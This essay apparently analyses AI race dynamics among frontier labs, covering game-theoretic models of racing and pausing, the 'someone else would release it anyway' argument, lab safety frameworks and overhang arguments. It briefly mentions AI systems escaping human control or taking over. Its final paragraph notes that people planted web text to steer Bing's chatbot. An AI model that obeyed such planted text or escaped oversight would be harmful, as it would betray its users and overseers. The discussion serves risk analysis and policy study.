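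Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. The player who went furthest won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

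Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one. They found practically no difference (−0.03 standard deviations). Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, although a figure caption in the paper states the reverse.

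The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This could be retaliation or fear of falling behind, but it could also partly reflect pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe. In a separate analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.057), compared with about 90% in the main analysis.

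The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048). The effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

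Unlike these players, a frontier lab has many rivals, regulators to satisfy and years to plan. Some players may also have misjudged their own interests. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would each have earned 59 units. In the 90% group, a player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would have won about 122 units but kept them only one time in ten, for an average of 12. Players in that group still chose Unsafe often. A company with analysts and months to decide would probably notice the gap between 59 and 12.

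Two features of the experiment matter even more for extinction risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game had no shared catastrophe. Every pair of players also faced the same degree of competition, so the experiment cannot show whether closer competition makes people less careful. It does offer some evidence that people respond to a rival's risky move by making one themselves.

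### When waiting stops being valuable

Labs also have to decide when to deploy a system, and uncertainty normally favours waiting. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a factory that is equally likely to be worth $180 million or $40 million, and it will learn which in a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is $10 million. If it waits, it will build only in the good case, for an expected profit of $40 million. A rival makes waiting less attractive because it may take the market in the meantime. The company should build now if the chance of losing the market is more than 75%.

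A company that waits does at least avoid the loss if its rival's factory fails. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines what happens without that protection, when one player's failure would ruin everyone. Let V be the value of an advanced AI system, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each of two players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

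- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first, and
- −(1 − π)D for the player that lets its rival deploy first.

The term with D appears in both, so it cancels. A player does better by going first whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off.

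If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. At a value of 100, the expected payoff is −130 from deploying first and −200 from letting the rival deploy first. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race against their own interests. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

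Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D, or 100 in the example. Because this premium grows with D, such a player is more eager to deploy first the more it fears a catastrophe.

Tan's result requires D to cancel, which happens only if the rival of a player who waited would deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. But Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that deployed later might deploy something safer. Suppose the extra time raised π from 0.8 to 0.85. At a value of 100 and with D at 1,000, going first would still be better by 20 units. With D at 2,000, waiting would be better by 30, so the larger catastrophe would deter the players.

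The comparison also leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can restrain themselves if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players are deciding whether to start a race, whereas his are already in one and take the rival's acceleration as given. But the rival may be accelerating in response to what the first player does.

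### When labs can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. Unlike Tan's players, the leader can reduce the danger on its own by pausing while safety research catches up.

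Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh then compare the hazard of racing, adjusted for how it changes over time, with two thresholds:

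- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and a race in which both firms always go at top speed is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that paces while its rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. For firms between the thresholds, assurance that the other will also pace matters more than a change of goals.

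A "low" hazard in this model can still be deadly, because it is low only relative to the profits from progress. Firms that race forever under a constant hazard will eventually suffer a disaster. They accept this because they discount distant profits and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly raced for a year would gain a lead equal to half a year's progress at top speed before its rival could react. In their model, when the hazard is moderate, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. This matters for labs that keep their best models for internal use, as OpenAI and Anthropic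 now do. A lab can shorten the delay without selling anything, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow its internal progress.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. In their model, each team makes a single choice, so it can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check whether the other firm is keeping to a slower pace. Publishing a model's test scores is therefore more likely to help if labs are already trying to slow down together.

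Whether competing labs stop depends on trust as well as information. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and studies two firms that must each decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. When each firm also doubts that its rival would ever stop, they always race to disaster if trust is very low. If trust is moderate, finding out faster can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

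### More labs and a faster frontier

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains this much as Tan does, saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

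A successful launch also attracts money. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, some of the additional money can go to safety and reduce the risk. A boom that funds existing labs therefore affects risk differently from one that creates new labs, though investors often do both.

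Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition might speed up frontier AI development. He models labs going through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In his main scenario, three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that sets the same share for all of them.

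| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff, before a lab would accept it. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A lab on its own counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. It requires another 7.5 points because the delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial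 prize. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it would cut the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would require together.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that this choice makes sense. The 7.5 points are therefore whatever value is needed to explain a speed he had already assumed. The model does produce the 69 months, but that figure depends on his assumption that a year of safety research at the normal rate removes nearly two-thirds of the hazard at every later stage.

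A common rule reduces risk by less if racing is less dangerous. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize explains 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario. His method does not work below a risk of about 12%, because labs would race faster than he assumes even without a prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophe, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

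In Gan's model, a lab has little reason to slow down alone. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would slow down in response to a credible commitment. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize, and that in his main scenario rivals would not react to a very slight slowdown. He also doubts that voluntary safety promises, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, would slow the race. The accord doesn't limit speed.

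In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the full hazard of the research it adds to the shared pool. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Selling an AI model without revealing how it works would not end the competition for the prize.

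### Winners, trade-offs and punishment

Most of these results depend on a large prize for coming first. In Tan's model, if the second player keeps a share S of the value, a player gains by going first only when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). In the earlier example, a share of 30% raises this minimum from 12.5 to about 31. As the share approaches one half, the reason to go first disappears. In Gan's results, the risk of catastrophe also falls, from 75% to 49%, if arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize.

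Today's AI market doesn't look like a race with one winner, because several labs earn large revenues and a leading AI system can lose ground quickly, as the OpenRouter sales data showed. The race models probably fit ordinary product launches less well than they fit the last stage before a system powerful enough to shut out every competitor. But a lab that believes that stage is close may already behave as if there will be only one winner.

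The models also assume that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise assumes that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. But a reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum post about Armstrong and colleagues' model, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. Training on human feedback, for example, made assistants both safer and easier to sell. Competition gives labs no reason to neglect that kind of work, but it does threaten precautions that customers don't notice, such as long tests before internal use or a decision not to train a model at all.

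Labs may also use additional safety as a reason to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers and regulators who might punish accidents. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster harms all firms equally. Both simplifications make the race look more dangerous. In the case with enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the risk was 0.6. If a failure by the leader still left the follower with a payoff of 0.25, the follower would have less reason to overtake, and the risk would fall to 0.4. If instead a team that caused a disaster faced a penalty of 0.25, the risk would fall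 to about 0.33.

Neither change helps much with extinction, because customers and courts can punish labs only for accidents that people survive. Tan argues that liability could still deter labs, since they can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. In his model, the liability would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, which is far more than any company could pay. A regulator could instead require precautions before deployment. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such rules are hard to apply across borders, and that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

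## The argument that someone else would release it anyway

A lab's managers could accept everything in the race models and still decide to launch. They could argue that a rival is about to sell something just as capable, so holding back would change little except when the product appears and who sells it. This argument is sometimes correct, though many readers will distrust it because people have defended arms sales to brutal regimes in the same way. Whether it is correct for a particular launch depends mostly on facts about the rival.

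### What has to be true of the rival

Suppose a rival would launch a comparable product in T months (the counterfactual delay) if the first mover held back. Investors, customers and other labs would then react to the rival's launch, so launching now brings their reaction forward by at most about T months.

It brings dangerous AI forward by less than that. Say that the field advances at a steady speed until somebody launches, and that the launch makes it faster by a fraction a from then on. If the launch happens T months earlier, dangerous systems arrive earlier by

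aT/(1 + a) months.

If a launch makes the field progress 25% faster, a rival six months behind will match the launched system 1.2 months earlier than it otherwise would have. A rival six weeks behind will match it about eight days earlier.

Defenders of going first add that a careful first mover may replace a careless one. But after one lab launches a model, its rival can launch too, and the public then has both, unlike a job vacancy that only one applicant can fill. A careful launch keeps a careless product off the market only if it takes so many customers that the rival gives up, or if it pushes the rival to use better safeguards.

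For the limit of T months to be small and reliable, four things must be true of the rival:

- It is able to launch a comparable product.
- It is willing to.
- It would do so soon.
- It would do so whether or not the first mover held back.

The limit also applies only to a single launch. If each launch makes rivals' next models arrive earlier, a lab that releases two months ahead of them ten times may speed up the field by much more than two months, even though each decision looked harmless.

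### Able and willing

A rival may have trained an equally good model and still lack the chips to sell it widely. Moonshot had this problem after it launched Kimi K3, and so did OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model had strained its computing capacity. For the argument to hold, the rival's model must also be comparable in the skill that makes the launch worrying. When Anthropic was deciding what to do with Mythos Preview, it mattered whether rivals' models could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which their general test scores indicated only roughly.

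Labs can easily mistake a rival's ability to release a model for willingness to release it. When ChatGPT came out, Google had kept LaMDA from general release for eighteen months. Anyone at OpenAI who assumed in 2022 that Google would launch any day because it had the technology might have been wrong by a year or more.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often leave valuable technologies alone. Her examples include human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but eleven years passed before anyone seriously tried to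 turn it into a drug. Grace guesses that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

Her examples were better evidence about AI in 2022 than they are now. Several labs earn large revenues from frontier models and launch new ones every few months, so a rival would almost certainly be willing to release an ordinary chatbot or coding model. It is less certain that a rival would be willing to release a model it considers dangerous. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve their safety and security.

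### Estimating the counterfactual delay

A lab could start by checking how long its rivals took to match earlier models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities on 7 April 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported much the same abilities in Astra. Going by those dates, OpenAI was just under five months behind.

The dates are a poor measure of when either lab first had the ability. Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview in February, and OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach this level before it finished its assessment. A deeper problem, which affects every estimate of this kind, is that OpenAI's engineers knew about Mythos Preview while they worked on Astra. T is the time OpenAI would have taken without knowing about Anthropic's results, which could be longer than the five months it took. Similarly, Google opened Bard to the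 public sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but that does not mean Google was sixteen weeks from launching a chatbot the day before ChatGPT appeared.

A lab should also average over the possible dates of a rival's launch rather than rely on the most likely one. Its analysts might give a 60% chance that a rival will launch in two months, a 30% chance that it will take a year, and a 10% chance that it will take three years. The most likely delay is two months, but the average is 8.4 months. Managers who plan around the most likely date would underestimate, by a factor of about four, how much sooner their own launch makes such a system available on average.

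Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a rival would soon release a similar model. Labs keep their best models for internal use, so a rival that seems a year behind may already have an equivalent. It may also have much less than rumours suggest, since staff, investors and journalists all have reasons to exaggerate how close a competitor is. Public evidence such as chip purchases, job advertisements and past release patterns can narrow the estimates, and forecasters without a stake in the launch can help correct for wishful thinking. Asking the rival directly would involve competitors exchanging launch plans, which is risky under competition law.

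Errors in these estimates also don't cancel out across the industry. If five labs could launch the same kind of product, the one that thinks its rivals are closest to launching has the most reason to go first. Its launch then prompts the other labs to react, including those with more accurate estimates.

### When every lab believes it of the others

Believing that a rival will go ahead can make it true. Grace shows this with a simple game in which two players each own things worth 10 units, and building powerful AI costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player that builds alone takes everything the other owns, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything for both. A player's average payoffs become:

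| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both hold back, they lose nothing, and if both build, each loses 6 on average. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the risk of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, a player should build only if the other is likely enough to build.

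At a risk of 50%, "likely enough" means more than 20%, so two players who each see a 30% chance that the other will build will both build, and each will think its fears were justified. At a risk of 70%, a player would need to be about 71% sure that the other would build before building made sense. Grace says she invented the payoffs to show that the existence of a competitor does not by itself make racing the selfishly rational choice.

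In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace argued that AI differs from a classic arms race because "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. Seeing other cities haul wooden horses through their gates is evidence of what those cities believe, but it doesn't show that the horses contain treasure. Likewise, a lab that watches its competitors hurry learns that they are willing to launch, but can't conclude from this that hurrying is wise.

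Few people think an ordinary product launch carries a 45% risk of disaster. Most individual launches fall in the range of risk where Grace's simple game is an arms race. Her objection is strongest for labs deciding whether to build or deploy a system that could itself take over.

Grace has a second model in which the risk is low. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other side. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A side's best response is still to put everything into safety, even though it then loses the race, because its work brings the winner halfway to full safety. Grace says friends have objected that the other side might not use the safety research and might have worse values. She accepts that the results of such models depend on their assumptions. For a real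 lab, the best choice depends largely on whether its rivals would use the safety research it published.

Grace also argues that if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Similarly, a lab that hears its rivals say they would wait if others did can propose that they all wait. The "someone else would do it" argument leaves out this option.

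### Making no difference and being responsible

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks this is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also notes that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or a torturer, since someone else can always be found to do those jobs.

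Glover doesn't think the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", answers this argument. Fully described, the scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person was waiting to take, and if everyone took such jobs only in those circumstances, the outcome would be no worse. Glover instead looks for consequences that the scientist has overlooked. The scientist could have done useful research. Refusing on principle might influence colleagues, and it would let him campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that these effects might not be enough to change the decision for an obscure researcher with a large family and no other offers. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would be in a different position. A frontier lab is more like Russell, because there are few such labs, and governments, journalists and competitors watch what they do.

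Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A launch can work the same way if it persuades a hesitant rival that caution is no longer normal in the industry. The lab then cannot treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed, because its own choice helps determine what they do.

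Another of Glover's examples concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, and later feel guilty. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the villagers' hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, yet every bowl is empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss, which adds up to a whole lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, contrasts such cases with elections, where a single vote may have no effect on who wins. If each bit of haste adds slightly to the danger from AI, a launch that brings that danger forward by eight days does a small harm. A lab may decide that the benefits outweigh this harm, but should not count it as zero.

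In 2014, William MacAskill used replaceability to defend people who take lucrative but morally controversial jobs in order to give the money away, since someone else would have done the job and probably kept the salary. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Neither made a difference, because either bullet alone would have killed the victim, but Parfit thought each had still acted wrongly because together they killed him. Two labs that launch the same dangerous product in the same week could be in that position.

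Cases like these show why it helps to separate whether an act makes the outcome worse from whether the person who did it is responsible for the harm. If a lab's model helps an attacker, the lab has some responsibility even if a rival's model would have helped him a week later. Conversely, a lab that estimated T honestly and carefully but was badly wrong may have made the world much worse without deserving much blame.

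Glover himself thinks that outcomes should decide what to do. He discusses Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me, and objects that people who follow it may avoid guilt while others suffer the consequences. He says we can admire someone's refusal and still think it was the wrong decision. On his view, a lab would be making a mistake if it held back only to avoid blame, knowing that a worse product would take its place. The Pomona notes point out that he doesn't fully answer people who think it unfair to leave a shared duty to others even when nobody has to work harder as a result.

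The notes also raise the practical worry that people who believe a bad act is permissible when it makes no difference will talk themselves into all sorts of bad acts. Labs are especially exposed to this temptation because they stand to make a great deal of money if they conclude that they may as well launch.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A lab can protect itself against wishful thinking to some extent by writing down in advance when a rival's conduct would change its own. OpenAI did this in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets safeguards for models whose capability is "High", meaning that they could make existing routes to severe harm easier, or "Critical", meaning that they could open up new ones. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to "rigorously confirm" that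 this has happened, and may go ahead only if:

- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- OpenAI tells the public that it is making the change; and
- OpenAI's own safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it provides evidence of this.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

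The clause is safer than the general argument because it requires confirmation. Two labs that only suspected each other could not use it, so it does not create the self-fulfilling forecasts possible in Grace's game. Two labs with identical clauses also could not keep lowering each other's protections, since each would have to remain more protective than the other. However, a third lab with no such rule could cause both to lower their protections to just above its own level.

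The wording is looser in other places. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the public announcement, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers one that develops it. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group is also to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so a rival's launch could influence a decision without any public acknowledgement. Several labs would be reasoning like the bandits with the beans if each decided that its own small change did not "meaningfully" increase the risk.

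The clause also makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, a second model with the same skill may add little danger. But each model that might escape human control adds a new risk. If two such models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one will do so is 9.75%, so a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax safeguards against loss of control.

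Some critics doubt that the framework binds OpenAI much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before it had a model at that level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and would have stronger safeguards. OpenAI added protection in this case, but a 20% cost that a careless rival avoids is the kind of pressure that could lead a lab to use the clause.

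### Anthropic's change of policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on what other labs did, but Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers weren't keeping to similar commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed in April, kept the appendix.

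Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The case for dropping the promise to pause applies the replaceability argument to a whole company. If a careful lab stops while others continue, the field may advance almost as fast, with less careful developers setting the pace. Anthropic's wider strategy concerns how much a leading lab can achieve by staying in the race, but the case for the change also assumes that rivals would not have slowed down in response to a pause.

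GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, gives the change qualified support in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it would not follow. It values the roadmap and the risk reports, though it notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place.

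Withdrawing a promise to pause does little harm if rivals never believed it, but if the promise was holding them back, withdrawing it may be enough to start the spiral. In Grace's game with a 50% risk of disaster, a player would switch from holding back to building if it raised its estimate of the other player's chance of building from 10% to 30%. It is hard to know from outside whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ever found Anthropic's promise credible enough to hold them back.

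A lab that fears being the only one to stop can still promise to stop if the others do. In September 2026, Siddiqui reported, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each agreed limit. They did not specify where the first limit lies or how a lab would show that its safeguards were adequate, so no lab can yet use the proposal to predict what its rivals will do.

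## How an early release might lower the risk

The argument that someone else would release a model anyway can at best show that a launch does little harm. Some people make the bolder claim that early releases reduce the danger. They argue that regular launches prevent a sudden jump in capability later, that real users find faults a lab's own tests miss, and that people take AI seriously only once they can try it.

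### Overhangs and sudden jumps

An overhang is unused capacity, such as chips, money or known methods, that could later allow a sudden jump in capability. If labs hold back while this capacity builds up, progress may look slow for years and then become too fast for anyone to respond to.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman argued for deploying successively more powerful systems so that people and institutions could adjust while the stakes were low. He thought it safest for AGI to come early and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power.

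Altman also said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, likens this to an oil company that keeps pumping and promises to act once climate change becomes a crisis. He asks whether profits would bias such a company towards waiting for a final proof that never comes. Altman did not say how OpenAI would recognise that the downsides had come to outweigh the benefits.

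Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, gave a more detailed version of the overhang argument. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Critics said that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) answered that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He would rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

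Even so, Christiano concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, but he estimated that slowing down would still have done a little good.

Whether holding back releases leads to a jump in capability depends on what accumulates in the meantime. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) of today's best model. If labs release steadily, revenue pays for more chips, effective computing power grows tenfold a year, and the dangerous system arrives after four years. If labs instead release nothing for three years, spending stays flat and only methods improve, at threefold a year. Effective computing power then grows 27-fold before the first release, and the dangerous system still needs another increase of about 370-fold.

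| Path | Years until the dangerous system | Growth in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady releases | 4 | 10-fold |
| Three-year wait, then catching up within one year | 4 | 370-fold |
| Three-year wait, then catching up over two years | 5 | 19-fold |
| Three-year wait, with nothing stored up | 5.6 | 10-fold |

If everything accumulates during the wait, waiting gains no time and makes the last year far more abrupt. If nothing accumulates, waiting gains 19 months, and progress is never faster than it would have been without the wait.

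As methods improve, AI developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power could match it in a little over two years if the leader paused. But Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

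Chips and money are less likely to pile up unused. Companies build AI data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI, and successful launches attract both customers and investors, as ChatGPT's did. Releases therefore create much of the capacity that they are supposed to use up. In a reply posted under *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critic of pausing doubts that the companies and funding behind today's AI would survive a pause. He means this as an objection, but if he is right, there would also be less unspent money when the pause ended. Existing chips would remain, however, so the outcome would probably fall between the second and last rows of the table.

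Christiano's advice has changed as AI has advanced. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He wanted labs to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Chips could pile up during such a pause, so he presumably thinks some overhang is now worth accepting.

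Somebody has to release models regularly to avoid an overhang, but it matters little who goes first. If a rival would launch in two months, going first prevents at most two months of build-up. A lab that is far ahead could itself cause the jump by launching its best model all at once. For such a lab, the argument supports releasing in small steps but not hurrying.

### What real users find

Altman's essay also recommended learning from use, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI would deploy weaker systems first, so that it would face fewer situations where it had only one chance to get something right.

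Real use exposes rare faults mainly because there is so much of it. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A lab that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then hold 100 million conversations, the fault will appear about 100 times.

Users also do things that testers don't think of. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, some people tried to steer its behaviour by planting text on the web for it to find. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that standard benchmarks did not involve web search, so good scores were little guide to how the system would cope with such attacks.

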